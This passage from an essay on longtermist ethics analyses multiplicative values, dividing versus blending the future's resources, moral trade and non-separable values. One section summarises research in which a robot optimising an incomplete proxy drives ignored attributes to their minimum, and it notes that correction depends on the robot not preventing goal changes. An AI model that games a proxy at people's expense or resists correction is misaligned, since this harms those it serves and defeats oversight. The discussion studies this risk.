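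Every future in the model is also better than extinction, since a product of positive numbers is positive. One reader of the series called this a major mistake. Humanity might spread suffering wildlife across the universe, deny moral consideration to digital minds or punish wrongdoers excessively, and any of these could make the future worse than extinction. Letting all the scores go below zero wouldn't fix this, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one. Total utilitarianism avoids the problem because only one of its two factors, average wellbeing, can be negative. The other is the number of beings, so a larger miserable population is worse than a smaller one.

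A more general fix would keep the product for good things and subtract a separate amount for bad ones. Sharing could then be worth less to a group, because its rival's galaxies could be worse for it than empty ones. If the rival's galaxies have a cross-value of −0.5 and the group's own values are linear, an equal division gives the group 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, half of what it would get if the rival left its galaxies empty.

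### Why requirements might multiply

Moorhouse and MacAskill support the model with a long list of mistakes that a rich and peaceful society could make without noticing. It might treat digital minds as property, or give them votes and soon find that they outnumber everyone else. It might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. Or it might fill space with copies of one excellent life when variety mattered. They don't claim to know the right answers, and they think often no answer is safe on every reasonable view.

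They also argue that the present world is already a catastrophe according to most moral views. For opponents of abortion, the catastrophe is more than 70 million abortions a year. For people who care equally about everyone on Earth, it is the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases. For anyone who gives weight to animals, it includes the tens of billions that live in misery on farms, whose suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries.

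These examples are good evidence that one flaw can greatly reduce a future's value. They are weaker evidence for multiplication, because someone who subtracts the suffering of farm animals from the happiness of people would reach the same conclusion. The two approaches differ as the rest of the world improves. If we subtract, the farms remove the same amount of value however well people live, whereas if we multiply, they remove a fixed fraction of the total, so the loss is larger in a better world.

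Wealth and wellbeing are more direct analogies for the form of the model. Individual wealth roughly follows the distribution we would expect if several factors were multiplied together, and people who do well on all of them end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. Wellbeing may be similar. Someone with good relationships, enough money and excellent physical health but severe depression may have a life closer to the median than to the best.

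The analogy with wealth is about causes. Even if talent and luck multiply to produce money, freedom and happiness may not multiply to produce value. The example of depression is closer, but depression also damages friendships and work. It could make a life much worse by reducing several goods at once, even if the values of those goods simply add.

People who would accept less of one good in exchange for more of another will also find the model too strict. Multiplying the scores does allow some trade, since a future that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 on freedom can recover the loss by rising from 0.4 to 0.8 on happiness. But no score can exceed 1, so if happiness is already nearly perfect, more of it can't make up for a serious loss of freedom. Someone who trades goods at a constant rate is averaging their scores, and would value the future with the six scores at 0.78.

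Even if every requirement is indispensable, the product is only one possible rule. Another is its sixth root, the geometric mean of the six scores, which is 0.53 here. The geometric mean ranks futures in the same order as the product, and it is also zero whenever one score is zero. But it rates this future as mostly great, while the product rates it as nearly worthless. The two rules lead to different choices only when gambles are involved. Yudkowsky's examples don't show which rule to use, because something is missing altogether in each of them and both rules then give zero.

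We can define the scores more precisely using gambles. A future's score on freedom is the value of an otherwise perfect future with that much freedom. A score of 0.5 then means a loss of freedom so serious that we would just barely accept an even chance of extinction to repair it. If we multiply the scores, a second flaw of this size halves the remaining value, and a third halves it again. Five such flaws leave 0.03, which is less surprising given how bad each flaw has to be.

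Many people will still feel that a prosperous, free and peaceful world must be worth most of what is possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this feeling may resemble the hedonic treadmill, in which people expect one more improvement to make them content, then raise their standards once they get it. After living in a seemingly near-perfect world, we might notice how much better it could be, which is a reason to distrust our first impression. But people who have adapted to good conditions may also complain too much, so their later dissatisfaction isn't clearly a better guide.

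### Blending in halves

Suppose, purely for illustration, that two groups use the same galaxies for a mixture of their aims, and each group scores the blend at 0.5 on each of its five requirements. Each then values the blend at 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If they instead divided the galaxies equally, and each had linear values and placed no value on the other's half, each would get 0.5. To match that, the blend would have to score about 0.87 on every requirement, or about 0.97 if there were twenty requirements.

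Tomasik's compromise between the ecologists and the animal welfarists, which each side rates at 60% of complete victory, looks fragile if their values multiply several requirements together. If the deal scored 60% on each of five requirements, it would be worth only about 8% of complete victory. To be worth 60% overall, it would have to score about 90% on each.

How the parties distribute their concessions also matters. A blend that scores 0.8 on all five requirements is worth 0.33. One that scores 1 on four and 0 on the fifth has the same average but is worth nothing. Negotiators often settle disputes by letting each side win outright on some issues, which would be disastrous if both sides had strict requirements on all of them. It works well for issues that matter to only one side.

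However, similar groups may disagree about only one or two of their requirements. For example, both may want happiness and knowledge in full but disagree about how much variety there should be. If a blend gives each side everything else in full and 0.5 on variety, each gets 0.5, the same as from an equal division. If it gives each side 0.7 on variety, each gets 0.7, so the blend is better. The loss therefore depends on how many requirements are in dispute, and shared requirements don't add to it, however many there are.

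Some disputes don't have a good midpoint. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who would want most of the accessible universe kept forever as a nature preserve, while others think a planet of flourishing lives is better than the barren rock it replaces. Lightly settling every star system might satisfy neither group. Dividing the star systems, with half left empty, would at least give each side what it wanted in half the universe.

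### Where the multiplication happens

Dividing the universe protects a group only if the group multiplies its requirements separately within each region. Suppose that a group perfects its own half of the universe, and that its rival's half scores zero on all five of the group's requirements. If the group multiplies within each half and then adds the results, its own half contributes 0.5 and the rival's contributes nothing, so the future is worth 0.5. If the group instead averages each requirement over the whole future before multiplying, each average is 0.5 and the future is worth about 0.03, as little as the blend.

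If one side has a share s and its rival provides nothing of value, this second method gives the value curve v(s) = sᴺ, where N is the number of requirements. With ten requirements, the curve is s¹⁰, which is steeply convex. So a value system can be close to all-or-nothing even if none of its requirements is extreme on its own.

The two methods can also differ in the other direction, as these examples of an equal division show. All of them assume five requirements.

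| Scores in the two halves | Multiply in each region, then add | Average over the whole future, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Own half perfect, rival's half zero on everything | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Own half perfect, rival's half 0.74 on everything | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| Own half perfect, rival's half perfect except for one zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each half perfect except for one zero, on different requirements | 0 | 0.25 |

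The last row shows why it is odd to average some requirements over the whole future. If everyone in one half is happy but enslaved, and everyone in the other half is free but miserable, happiness and freedom each average 0.5. The whole future then scores 0.25, although nobody in it is both happy and free. If it matters that the same people have both, the scores should be multiplied within each life or community, and a group can secure both in its own region.

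Diversity is different because it is a property of a collection of lives. A single galaxy could contain enormous variety, so a group might still achieve the diversity it wants within its own half of the universe. If it cares about variety across the whole universe, the unfamiliar lives in its rival's galaxies may even help. Other requirements, such as equality between everyone who ever lives, can't be met region by region.

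A product taken over the whole future doesn't always produce a convex curve, either. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of multiplication is total utilitarianism, which multiplies the number of beings by their average wellbeing. If a rival leaves its half empty, the number falls by half and the average stays the same. If the rival instead fills its half with beings who feel nothing, only the average falls by half. The total is 0.5 in both cases because only one factor has fallen. Very low values appear when a rival's half lowers several factors at once.

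### What an optimiser does to requirements it ignores

The toy model gives each requirement an average score of 0.5, as if nobody were pushing it up or down. A rival with different goals may push it down. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a similar result about a human who gives a robot an incomplete goal.

In the model, the world has L attributes, and the human's utility rises with each of them. The robot's goal, or proxy, rises with only some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so more of one leaves less for the others. Each attribute has a minimum. The robot changes the world step by step to increase the proxy and eventually gets as close as it can to the proxy's highest possible value.

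The first theorem is that if a robot settles in some final state, every attribute it ignores must be at its minimum there. If one were higher, the robot would not have settled, because it could get a better score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources for an attribute in its goal.

Reaching the minimum is not always a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is disastrous. The main condition is mathematical compactness, which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes the result either impossible or undesirable. If this holds for every level of utility, and at least one ignored attribute can fall low enough, then the robot eventually brings the human's utility down to any given level, whichever incomplete goal the human chooses. The paper also proves a converse, that if compactness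 fails, some incomplete goal lacks this guarantee of harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but they include only the first two in its goal. At first the system improves the outcome overall for its designers. Later, losses in diversity and wellbeing make the outcome worse overall than it was at the start.

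The human's utility in that example is a sum, so ignoring attributes can cause great harm even without multiplication. For someone whose values are a product, the first theorem alone implies that if an ignored requirement has a minimum of zero, an optimiser that converges will leave the product at zero, even if it shares every other requirement. This supports the assumption that a rival's half may score zero on some requirements, but only on those that the rival ignores and that compete with its aims. A rival who values happiness, for example, will still produce it.

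The paper concerns a human and a robot, and several of its assumptions fail for groups that can bargain. The robot has a fixed goal and can use any resources it likes, but a group with a stake in the future can demand that the plan include its requirements, or keep its own galaxies out of its rival's reach. The group can also insist on a minimum for each requirement, which replaces the natural minimum in the theorem. A rival who keeps the agreement but cares only about its own aims has no reason to provide more than that minimum. With five disputed requirements, the agreement would have to guarantee about 0.87 on each to match an equal division.

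The parties would also have to think of every requirement in advance. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, economists have long known that contracts can't specify what should happen in every situation, because people make mistakes, enforcement is difficult and drafting is costly. A requirement that nobody wrote down can fall to its natural minimum in a blend. With a division, each group can look after its own requirements as it discovers them, without giving the other side a complete list.

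The paper's remedies have counterparts in bargaining. If the robot keeps every attribute its goal ignores at its starting value, and the goal otherwise matches the human's utility, then any change that improves the robot's score also makes the human better off. Alternatively, the human can keep revising the goal. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough and, at each stage, pursues the attributes where resources currently do the most good. If the robot might waste resources, the human's safest choice is to switch it off at once.

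Revision also requires that the human can change the robot's goal without the robot preventing it. Similarly, a group in a blended future would have to keep enough power to reopen the agreement. That may be hard once the parties have spread over billions of galaxies.

### When the scores move together

The toy model assumes that a future's scores are independent. In reality, the same people might decide many of the questions, and a society that thinks carefully about digital minds may also think carefully about population and suffering. MacAskill (2025), in *How to Make the Future Better*, shows that if all five scores are always equal, the average worth of a future rises from 1/32 (0.03) to 1/6 (0.17). The average score on each requirement is still 0.5, but good scores now occur together, and the futures that have them are worth a great deal.

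Scores on different requirements can also be negatively correlated. A society might tolerate suffering because it respects people's autonomy, so that a high score on freedom comes with a low one on the relief of suffering. With two requirements, the average product is 0.25 if the scores are independent and 0.33 if they are always equal. If they always add up to 1, the average falls to 0.17.

MacAskill concludes from the favourable case that, surprisingly, it could be better for one decision-maker to settle all the important questions than for many people to settle one each, even if the single decision-maker does somewhat worse on each question. By the same arithmetic, if the decision-maker's scores are always equal to one another and spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, their average could fall as low as 0.36 before the advantage disappeared. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but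 warns that it should be treated carefully because centralised power has a terrible record. The rest of his essay mostly favours spreading power more widely.

However, if the five scores are multiplied within each region, nobody needs to control everything to get this benefit. Suppose that many groups each govern their own region, and that each group's five scores are equal. Some regions go very well and others badly, but their average value is still 1/6. If people instead average each requirement over the whole future before multiplying, the good and bad regions cancel out, each requirement averages close to 0.5, and the future is worth about 0.03. MacAskill's argument for a single ruler has its full force only if value works in this second way.

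### How many requirements there are

Readers of the series have drawn opposite conclusions from a model with many requirements. One argued that with hundreds of them, the expected future could fall short of the best by a factor of 10²⁰ or more. Improving the future would then be far more important than ensuring humanity survives, even if improving it were extremely difficult. Another pointed out that after any improvement, we would still get many other requirements wrong. If value is that fragile, the future will be an extreme failure whatever we do, so our efforts matter much more if value is less fragile.

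MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. He accepts the objection if there are a hundred, but it may not hold if there are five. He suggested that effort might achieve the most when value is the product of relatively few factors. People could then act where society had already got all but one factor right, or they could improve all the factors together.

The toy model supports the second suggestion better than the first. Raising a single requirement from an average of 0.5 to a guaranteed 1 doubles the expected worth of the future, but the gain is only 0.03 with five requirements and less than one part in 10³⁰ with a hundred. The same improvement gains 0.5 if all the other requirements are already perfect. But with five requirements and independent scores, the chance that the other four are all above 0.9 is one in ten thousand. If better institutions instead raise the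 average score on every requirement from 0.5 to 0.8, the gain is 0.30 with one requirement, 0.39 with two or three, 0.30 with five, 0.11 with ten and 0.01 with twenty. The gain is therefore largest in a middle range, but that range covers only a few requirements.

Having many requirements can also reduce what a group would achieve if it won everything. Suppose that, contrary to the assumption behind the value curve, a group with full control would score only 0.9 on each of twenty requirements, even by its own standards. The whole universe would then be worth 0.12 to it. If the scores are multiplied within each region, half the universe is worth 0.06, half as much as the whole. But if the group averages each requirement over the whole future before multiplying, and its rival's half scores zero on all of them, half the universe is worth about a ten-millionth.

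## Narrow optima, divided resources and uses that serve two values

If a group adds up value region by region, what it gets from ten billion galaxies depends on how well it uses each one. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the value a use produces per unit of resources its value-efficiency. They expect the best use to be far more value-efficient than almost any other use of the same matter and energy. If so, a rival's galaxies will usually be worth little to anyone but the rival, and a compromise between two ideals may disappoint both sides.

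### How far the best use is ahead of the rest

The argument starts from separability, the assumption that each region adds its worth regardless of what happens elsewhere. If this holds, some arrangement of matter and energy produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as many times as resources allow. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave open what this arrangement would be. It might be as large as a planet with a history spanning an epoch, or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

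People could use those resources in an astronomical number of ways. If only a tiny fraction of these uses are even half as efficient as the best, a future is mostly great only when most resources go to that fraction. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it very plausible that so few uses are this efficient, because they think value-efficiency is fat-tailed, meaning that a few cases are enormously far above the typical one. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers follow such distributions. They think the benefit per dollar of consumer goods and of health programmes around the world does too.

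Moorhouse and MacAskill see the same pattern in experiences. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky, who described moments connected with his epilepsy for which one could give ten years of life. They suspect both men were exaggerating, but still take the remarks as a sign of how good the best experiences are, and add that minds more complex than ours might have far better ones.

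In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) suggests that ordinary rating scales compress a long tail, so that the most intense pains are orders of magnitude worse than mild ones. He bases this partly on a pilot study in which people ranked and compared extreme experiences. In another pilot, 97 adults answered questions about the most intense pleasures and pains they could remember. Over half said that their most intense experiences were at least twice as intense as the second most intense.

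That result is compatible with very different distributions. If each person compares only three remembered episodes, and intensities follow an exponential distribution, which has no fat tail, the strongest episode would be at least twice as intense as the next for half of the respondents by chance alone. If people instead search through thousands of experiences, and intensities follow a power law, a standard fat-tailed distribution, the same answers would imply a tail so heavy that average intensity is infinite unless something caps it. People may also say "twice as intense" loosely, and an experience that is twice as intense may not be twice as good.

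Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue, without relying on the surveys, that anyone unsure whether value-efficiency is fat-tailed should average over the possibilities, and that the averaged distribution has a fat tail. This is correct, but it doesn't make a narrow target certain. Suppose that 40% of uses are at least half as good as the best if the tail is thin, and almost none are if it is fat. Someone who gives the two possibilities even odds should expect about 20% of uses to be that good. The argument is stronger when value is measured on a single absolute scale, because the best uses are then worth far more if the tail is fat.

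However, the target could be narrow even without fat tails. Suppose the worth of possible uses follows a bell curve, an average use is worth nothing, and the best available use is ten standard deviations above average. Then only about one use in 3.5 million is at least half as good as the best. With or without fat tails, a randomly chosen use would rarely be good, though people trying to produce something good don't choose at random.

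### What a narrow target does to a shared universe

A group with linear, separable values still gets 0.5 from half of the galaxies, no matter how rare its best arrangement is among all possible ones. Greater rarity lowers only the cross-value, because the rival is less likely to produce anything the group likes.

A blend is much more sensitive. The following example is only an illustration. Picture possible uses as points in a space, with similar uses close together, and suppose that the worth of a use to a group falls off with its distance d from the group's favourite:

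worth = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here σ measures how tolerant the group is of departures from its ideal. A use at a distance of σ from the ideal is worth 0.61 to the group, and one at 3σ is worth 0.01. Two equally tolerant groups with different ideals can either split the galaxies equally or fill all of them with the use midway between their ideals.

| Distance between the favourites | Worth of the midpoint | Cross-value | Worth of equal division |
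|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 2σ | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 2.35σ | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 3σ | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 5σ | 0.04 | 0.000004 | 0.50 |

If each group counts only its own half of a division, the midpoint is better than division when the favourites are less than about 2.35σ apart. The last column also includes what the rival's half is worth to each group, which lowers the limit to about 2.21σ. At 5σ, each side gets 0.04 from the midpoint and 0.5 from division.

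Even at short distances, the midpoint beats division only because the curve has a rounded top, so small departures from the ideal lose very little worth. If worth instead fell as exp(−d/σ), the curve would have a sharp peak, and even a small departure would reduce worth noticeably. The midpoint would then be no better than division at any distance, provided each side also counts the worth it finds in the other's half. Nobody knows which shape is more realistic, or how large σ is for any actual group. But a group that fears its target is narrow has good reason to prefer its own galaxies to a half-and-half design.

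### Moral trade

Groups that have divided the galaxies can still make deals with each other. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering, and her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally and eats meat mostly for convenience. They agree that he will give up meat if she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

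Victoria could also pay strangers to stop eating meat. Ord calls this mixed moral trade, because she would gain morally and they would gain financially. But if the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign, that is ordinary trade even if their moral views differ. The deal is possible because the charities need different things.

People with opposite views can also trade. Ord imagines Rebecca, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. They agree to send both donations to Oxfam instead, because their original gifts would largely cancel out. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then values the original two donations the same as $500 for their own cause, so $2,000 for Oxfam is better if a dollar there does more than a quarter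 as much good as a dollar for that cause.

Political scientist Krzysztof Pelc put similar offers to about 4,300 Americans in two survey experiments before the 2024 presidential election, reported in an early draft of *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025). In the first, people imagined that they and a political opponent each had $100 for opposing causes and could redirect both sums to a charity they both supported. About 86% accepted when the causes were the two main parties, and 73% when they were the two sides of the abortion debate. The second experiment, run in the last days of the campaign, included only Democrats and Republicans and offered public parks as the alternative. About 83% still accepted, though strong partisans were less willing (78%) than moderates (88%).

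The donations were imaginary, which may have made them easy to give up. The deals also save money that opponents would otherwise spend on defeating each other. Once groups have their own galaxies and no longer fight over them, there may be little such spending left to save.

Pelc's theory is more relevant to what happens after a division. He argues that trade is easiest among people with "pet issues", who care intensely about one thing and hardly at all about what others want. A vegetarian can agree to use open-source software in return for an open-source campaigner giving up meat, and neither makes much of a moral sacrifice. Polarisation makes such deals harder because people's views on separate issues line up with their party, a pattern Pelc calls "dimensional collapse". He thinks that if everyone had a different pet issue and trade were frictionless, people could do as well as if they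 all agreed on a single issue.

This result depends on being able to serve many causes at once. Paul can be vegetarian without using up the money he gives to the poor, but a galaxy full of happiness machines may have no room for a library. So the prospects for moral trade in a settled universe depend largely on whether the same galaxy can serve more than one set of values.

Trust is another obstacle. In Pelc's first experiment, the most common specific worry was that the other person would break the deal. Ord distinguishes this from a harder problem, which is that Victoria also has to trust that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Contracts can't establish what someone would have done without a deal. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible. These would help with broken promises, but they wouldn't stop a group from pretending that it had planned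 to use a galaxy it never wanted. Partly because of this harder problem, Ord doubts that moral trade could ever achieve gains on the scale of ordinary trade.

### Beings who are both blissful and wise

Forethought calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Hybrid goods can make views compatible even when each side's favourite use of resources is nearly worthless to the other. Forethought's example is a society of beings who are both blissful and wise.

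The hybrid works because hedonists are indifferent to wisdom, not opposed to it. They leave it out of their happiness machines only because it uses resources and adds nothing they value. If we picture value as height over the space of possible uses, the uses hedonists want form a long ridge, along which bliss stays high while wisdom varies. The ridge for lovers of wisdom runs in another direction, and the hybrid lies where the two cross. The midpoint example had no such crossing because each group cared about every departure from its favourite use.

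The amount of resources the hybrid needs limits how good it can be. Suppose that a maximally blissful being and a maximally wise one each need one unit of resources. If the components that produce bliss and wisdom have nothing in common, a being with both needs two units. The hybrid then gives each group half as much value per unit as its favourite, which is no better than an equal division. The hybrid does better only if some parts serve both purposes. If half of each being's resources go to such parts, the hybrid needs 1.5 units, and a universe full of hybrids gives each group about 67% of the value it would get from a universe full of its favourite. If 90% go to such parts, the hybrid needs 1.1 units, and each group gets about 91%.

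Both groups can benefit from hybrids even if their shares are unequal. Suppose that the hedonists control 90% of the resources, the lovers of wisdom control 10%, and a hybrid is worth 0.67 per unit to each. They could fill a fifth of the universe with hybrids and leave the rest to the hedonists. The hedonists would then get 0.93 and the lovers of wisdom 0.13, compared with 0.9 and 0.1 if they used their shares separately.

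Forethought's example doesn't show that bliss and wisdom can share this much of the resources each requires. A being in the most intense bliss possible may be unable to think, and wisdom may require doubt or disappointment. If either quality interferes with the other, the hybrid is worth less to at least one group than the resource requirements alone would suggest.

### The Milky Way deal

If one side is easily satisfied, both can do very well without a hybrid, as in Forethought's deal between total utilitarians and a group content with the Milky Way. Suppose the two start with an equal division. The easily satisfied group then has nearly everything it wants, with almost ten billion galaxies to spare. It can trade these for something it still cares about, such as help protecting its home galaxy. The trade raises the utilitarians from 0.5 to almost 1, and the easily satisfied group loses next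 to nothing.

The deal wouldn't work if both groups had linear values and found every galaxy equally useful. The group in the Milky Way would get one 20-billionth of what it could have had, so it would have no reason to accept. If neither side valued what the other built, every galaxy that changed hands would add as much value for one side as it removed for the other, so their totals would add up to 1 under any division.

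Whether people will be so easily satisfied depends partly on how wealth changes what they want. Forethought argues that the very rich will spend most of their resources on the desires that are slowest to reach diminishing returns. These desires needn't be moral. A person might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Someone who would now settle for comfort and safety might therefore want billions of galaxies once those cost them almost nothing.

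So the timing of the agreement matters. If people bargain while they still lack ordinary goods, many may give up claims to distant galaxies in exchange for those goods. If they bargain after becoming extremely rich, they already have these goods, and the value of what they still want may grow in proportion to resources.

Forethought roughly guesses that people with altruistic preferences might be about ten times as common among those with roughly linear preferences, who would still be competing for the distant galaxies, as in the whole population. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is altruistic, that everyone starts with an equal share, and that people who are easily satisfied trade away their distant galaxies. The altruists' share of the universe could then rise from 0.1% to around 1% before they made any deal with another linear group.

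### Two linear views

Forethought expects little further gain from compromise if the prevailing views are linear and value future goods as much as present ones. In principle, a hybrid use of resources could serve both views. But if each view's most efficient use is very specific, a hybrid is unlikely to give both sides much more than they would get by using their resources separately.

Similar views can be especially hard to combine. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both value worship but disagree about which god to worship, and they agree that nobody can worship both at once. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob are each likely to gain more from trading with Claudia than with each other, since people could, for instance, worship in a forest that she wants to protect.

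Annie and Bob could take turns. In one of Ord's examples, two people each have a project and would achieve significantly more by working together on one than by working separately, so they switch projects each week. But taking turns helps only if joint work achieves more than separate work. If worship has linear value, a congregation that spends half its time on each god produces no more of either kind of worship than two congregations half its size, each devoted to one god.

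The example shows that some similar views have no hybrid, but not that hybrids are rare in general. Many hybrids could exist even if each group's good uses are rare, because there are so many possible uses. If one use in a trillion is excellent for hedonists, and independently one in a trillion is excellent for lovers of wisdom, then one in 10²⁴ is excellent for both. Out of 10¹⁰⁰ possible uses, 10⁷⁶ would be excellent hybrids.

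Whether a hybrid use is worthwhile depends on how the best one compares with each side's favourite. In a simple model, each possible use has two independent scores, one for its worth per unit of resources to each group, and an average use is worth almost nothing. The groups search a vast number of uses for the best one that serves both equally well. How close it comes to each side's favourite depends on the shape of the upper tail of the score distribution.

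| Distribution of scores | Worth of the best equal hybrid to each side |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.71 |
| Exponential | 0.5 |
| Power law, with the best use a million times as good as a typical one | 0.001 |

An equal division is worth about 0.5 in every row, so hybrids do better than division under a bell curve, about the same under an exponential distribution and worse under a power law. Under a bell curve, a use is at least as likely to score fairly high on both values as extremely high on one, whereas under a power law extreme scores almost always occur one at a time. The fat tails that make a rival's galaxies disappointing would therefore also make good hybrids scarce, but the evidence for fat tails is weak.

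The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. Uses that need the same minds, energy supplies or living space can share them, which makes hybrids better than the model predicts. But near the limit of efficiency all matter is already in use, so serving the second group may mean taking something from the first. Forethought's pessimism is most convincing for pairs like Annie and Bob, who want incompatible things from the same minds at the same moment, and weaker for groups that care about different features of the same society.

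Even without hybrids, linear groups can gain from wanting different resources. Forethought illustrates moral trade with a millionaire who wants every Roman coin bearing Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth because other people care less about them. This holds even if his desire for coins is linear, so that twice as many are twice as good to him.

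Suppose that half of all resources are near Earth and half are far away. One group gets 80% of its possible value from the near half, and the other gets 80% from the far half. If they split each half equally, both get 50% of their possible value. If each takes the half it prefers, both get 80%. Both can still do better than an equal split if the second group values near and far resources equally. For example, the first group could take 90% of the near half and leave everything else to the second, so that the first gets 72% and the second gets 55%.

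The gain disappears if both groups rank resources the same way. Groups that plan to turn everything into their favourite kind of mind might all want the richest sources of energy, wherever these are. Forethought still expects differences over places and natural resources to be at least as relevant in a technologically mature society as they are today. Such differences are more likely to matter for groups that want to live on particular planets or preserve beautiful regions of space than for groups that would take everything apart.

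Groups can also gain by dividing up time, but only if at least one of them cares when things happen. Suppose one group counts only the first billion years and another counts all years equally. If the first billion years use up 1% of the resources, the impatient group can have that whole period and get everything it wants, while the patient group gets 0.99. This resembles the Milky Way deal, with a short period in place of a single galaxy.

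Different attitudes to risk don't help two linear groups trade either, although Forethought includes them among its lasting reasons for trade. Any group with a linear value curve values an even chance of getting a galaxy as much as half a galaxy for certain. A trade becomes possible if one side has concave values. Suppose there is an even chance, as far as anyone can tell, that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A cautious group with a claim to that galaxy might accept 40% of a safe one in exchange, and a linear group would gladly give that much for the claim.

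## Values that depend on the whole future

Dividing the galaxies suits a group that can judge its own region without knowing what happens elsewhere. But some people value a feature of the future as a whole, so the worth of their half of the universe depends on what the rival does with the other half.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give a formal definition of separability for populations. A ranking is separable if, for any populations X, Y and Z:

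X and Z together are better than Y and Z together exactly when X is better than Y

Here Z is everyone the choice doesn't affect, such as the people in a rival's galaxies. Total utilitarians have separable values, but average utilitarians don't. If a group could add a million people with a welfare of 6 to its own region, total utilitarians would favour this whatever the rival does. Average utilitarians would favour it if everyone else had an average welfare of 4, and oppose it if that average were 8.

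The worth of a share varies in the same way. If average utilitarians give everyone in their half a welfare of 10 and the rival leaves its half empty, the average is 10 and they lose nothing by sharing. If the rival instead settles its half with equally many people at a welfare of 4, the average falls to 7, though nobody in the average utilitarians' half is worse off. We can't describe this group with the value curve v(s) and the cross-value w, because neither is fixed until we know the rival's plans.

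### Wholes and their parts

The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a classic account of such values in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He called a whole an organic unity if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. In one of his examples, a beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, and so does consciousness by itself, but someone's awareness of the beautiful object has great value.

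Chappell's *Value Holism* applies a similar idea to populations. He wants to avoid the "repugnant conclusion" that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. One solution he suggests is that adding good lives to a world may make it worse, and the other appeals to the value of diversity.

An organic unity is a problem for dividing the future only if it spans more than one group's share. Looking at a painting happens in one place, so a group that values such experiences can create them in its own galaxies. But the groups that average each requirement over the whole future before multiplying care about a whole that no single region contains. The same can be true of people who want to forbid a practice everywhere, want equality across the universe, or value diversity.

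### Forbidding a practice everywhere

A group that abhors slavery still has separable values if, in the group's view, each enslaved person makes the future worse by the same amount. Slavery in a rival's galaxies then makes the future worse, but it doesn't change how much the group's own galaxies are worth. The group's values depend on the whole future only if harm in one place affects the worth of what happens elsewhere. In the extreme case, a single enslaved person anywhere makes everything worthless, so a group that shares the universe with slaveholders gets no value from its own half.

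This extreme view has the strange consequence that freeing all but one of a trillion slaves would achieve nothing. It also has to apply only to the future, because slavery has already existed on Earth and counting it would leave every future without value. People who call a practice absolutely forbidden often mean that nobody may engage in it, which is a rule about conduct. They can hold that rule and still think a future with one slave is far better than a future with a trillion.

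Even the extreme view doesn't require much control over resources. If the rival gives up slavery and keeps its promise, the group could be satisfied with a small share or none. Such a deal is harder to reach the more the rival wants slavery. It would be much harder for people who object to settling other star systems at all, because a ban would take away nearly everything a rival with linear values hopes to gain.

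### Equality across the universe

Tarsney and Thomas discuss several ways of valuing equality. One of them gives a population the value

total welfare − α × number of people × average difference in welfare between two people

where α is a number between 0 and 0.5 that sets how much inequality matters. Suppose that α is 0.4, that each settled half of the universe has the same number of people, and that everyone within a half has the same welfare. In the table, a future in which everyone has a welfare of 10 is worth 1.

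| Welfare in the group's half | Welfare in the rival's half | Worth of the future |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | empty | 0.5 |

Raising welfare in the group's half from 2 to 10 adds 0.56 if the rival's people are at 10, but only 0.24 if they are at 2. A total utilitarian would count the gain as 0.4 in both cases. The last row also shows that the group would rather the rival's half be empty than contain people at a welfare of 2. Those lives have positive welfare, but the inequality they create outweighs it.

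This dependence largely disappears if there is a large enough population that neither side can affect. Tarsney and Thomas prove that many non-separable views then agree with separable ones. Average utilitarianism agrees with a view on which adding a person is good only if their welfare exceeds a critical level, here the average welfare of the unaffected population. Many egalitarian views agree with prioritarianism, on which benefits matter more for people who are worse off.

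For example, suppose that a vast unaffected population all has a welfare of 5. With the formula above, each additional person at welfare w then contributes approximately

w − 0.8 × (distance between w and 5)

A person at 10 contributes 6 and a person at 2 contributes −0.4, so raising someone from 2 to 10 adds 6.4, whatever the rival does. The group may still dislike the rival's half, but it can again value its own half separately.

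Unaffected populations could include past animals and distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas think it plausible that they outnumber everyone who could ever live in the part of the universe we can affect by orders of magnitude, though this is partly a claim about aliens nobody has observed. How large the unaffected population has to be for the result to hold depends on the options being compared. The result doesn't apply to someone who cares only about equality between the groups sharing the reachable galaxies. Tarsney and Thomas acknowledge a similar challenge from versions of average utilitarianism that count only the future population.

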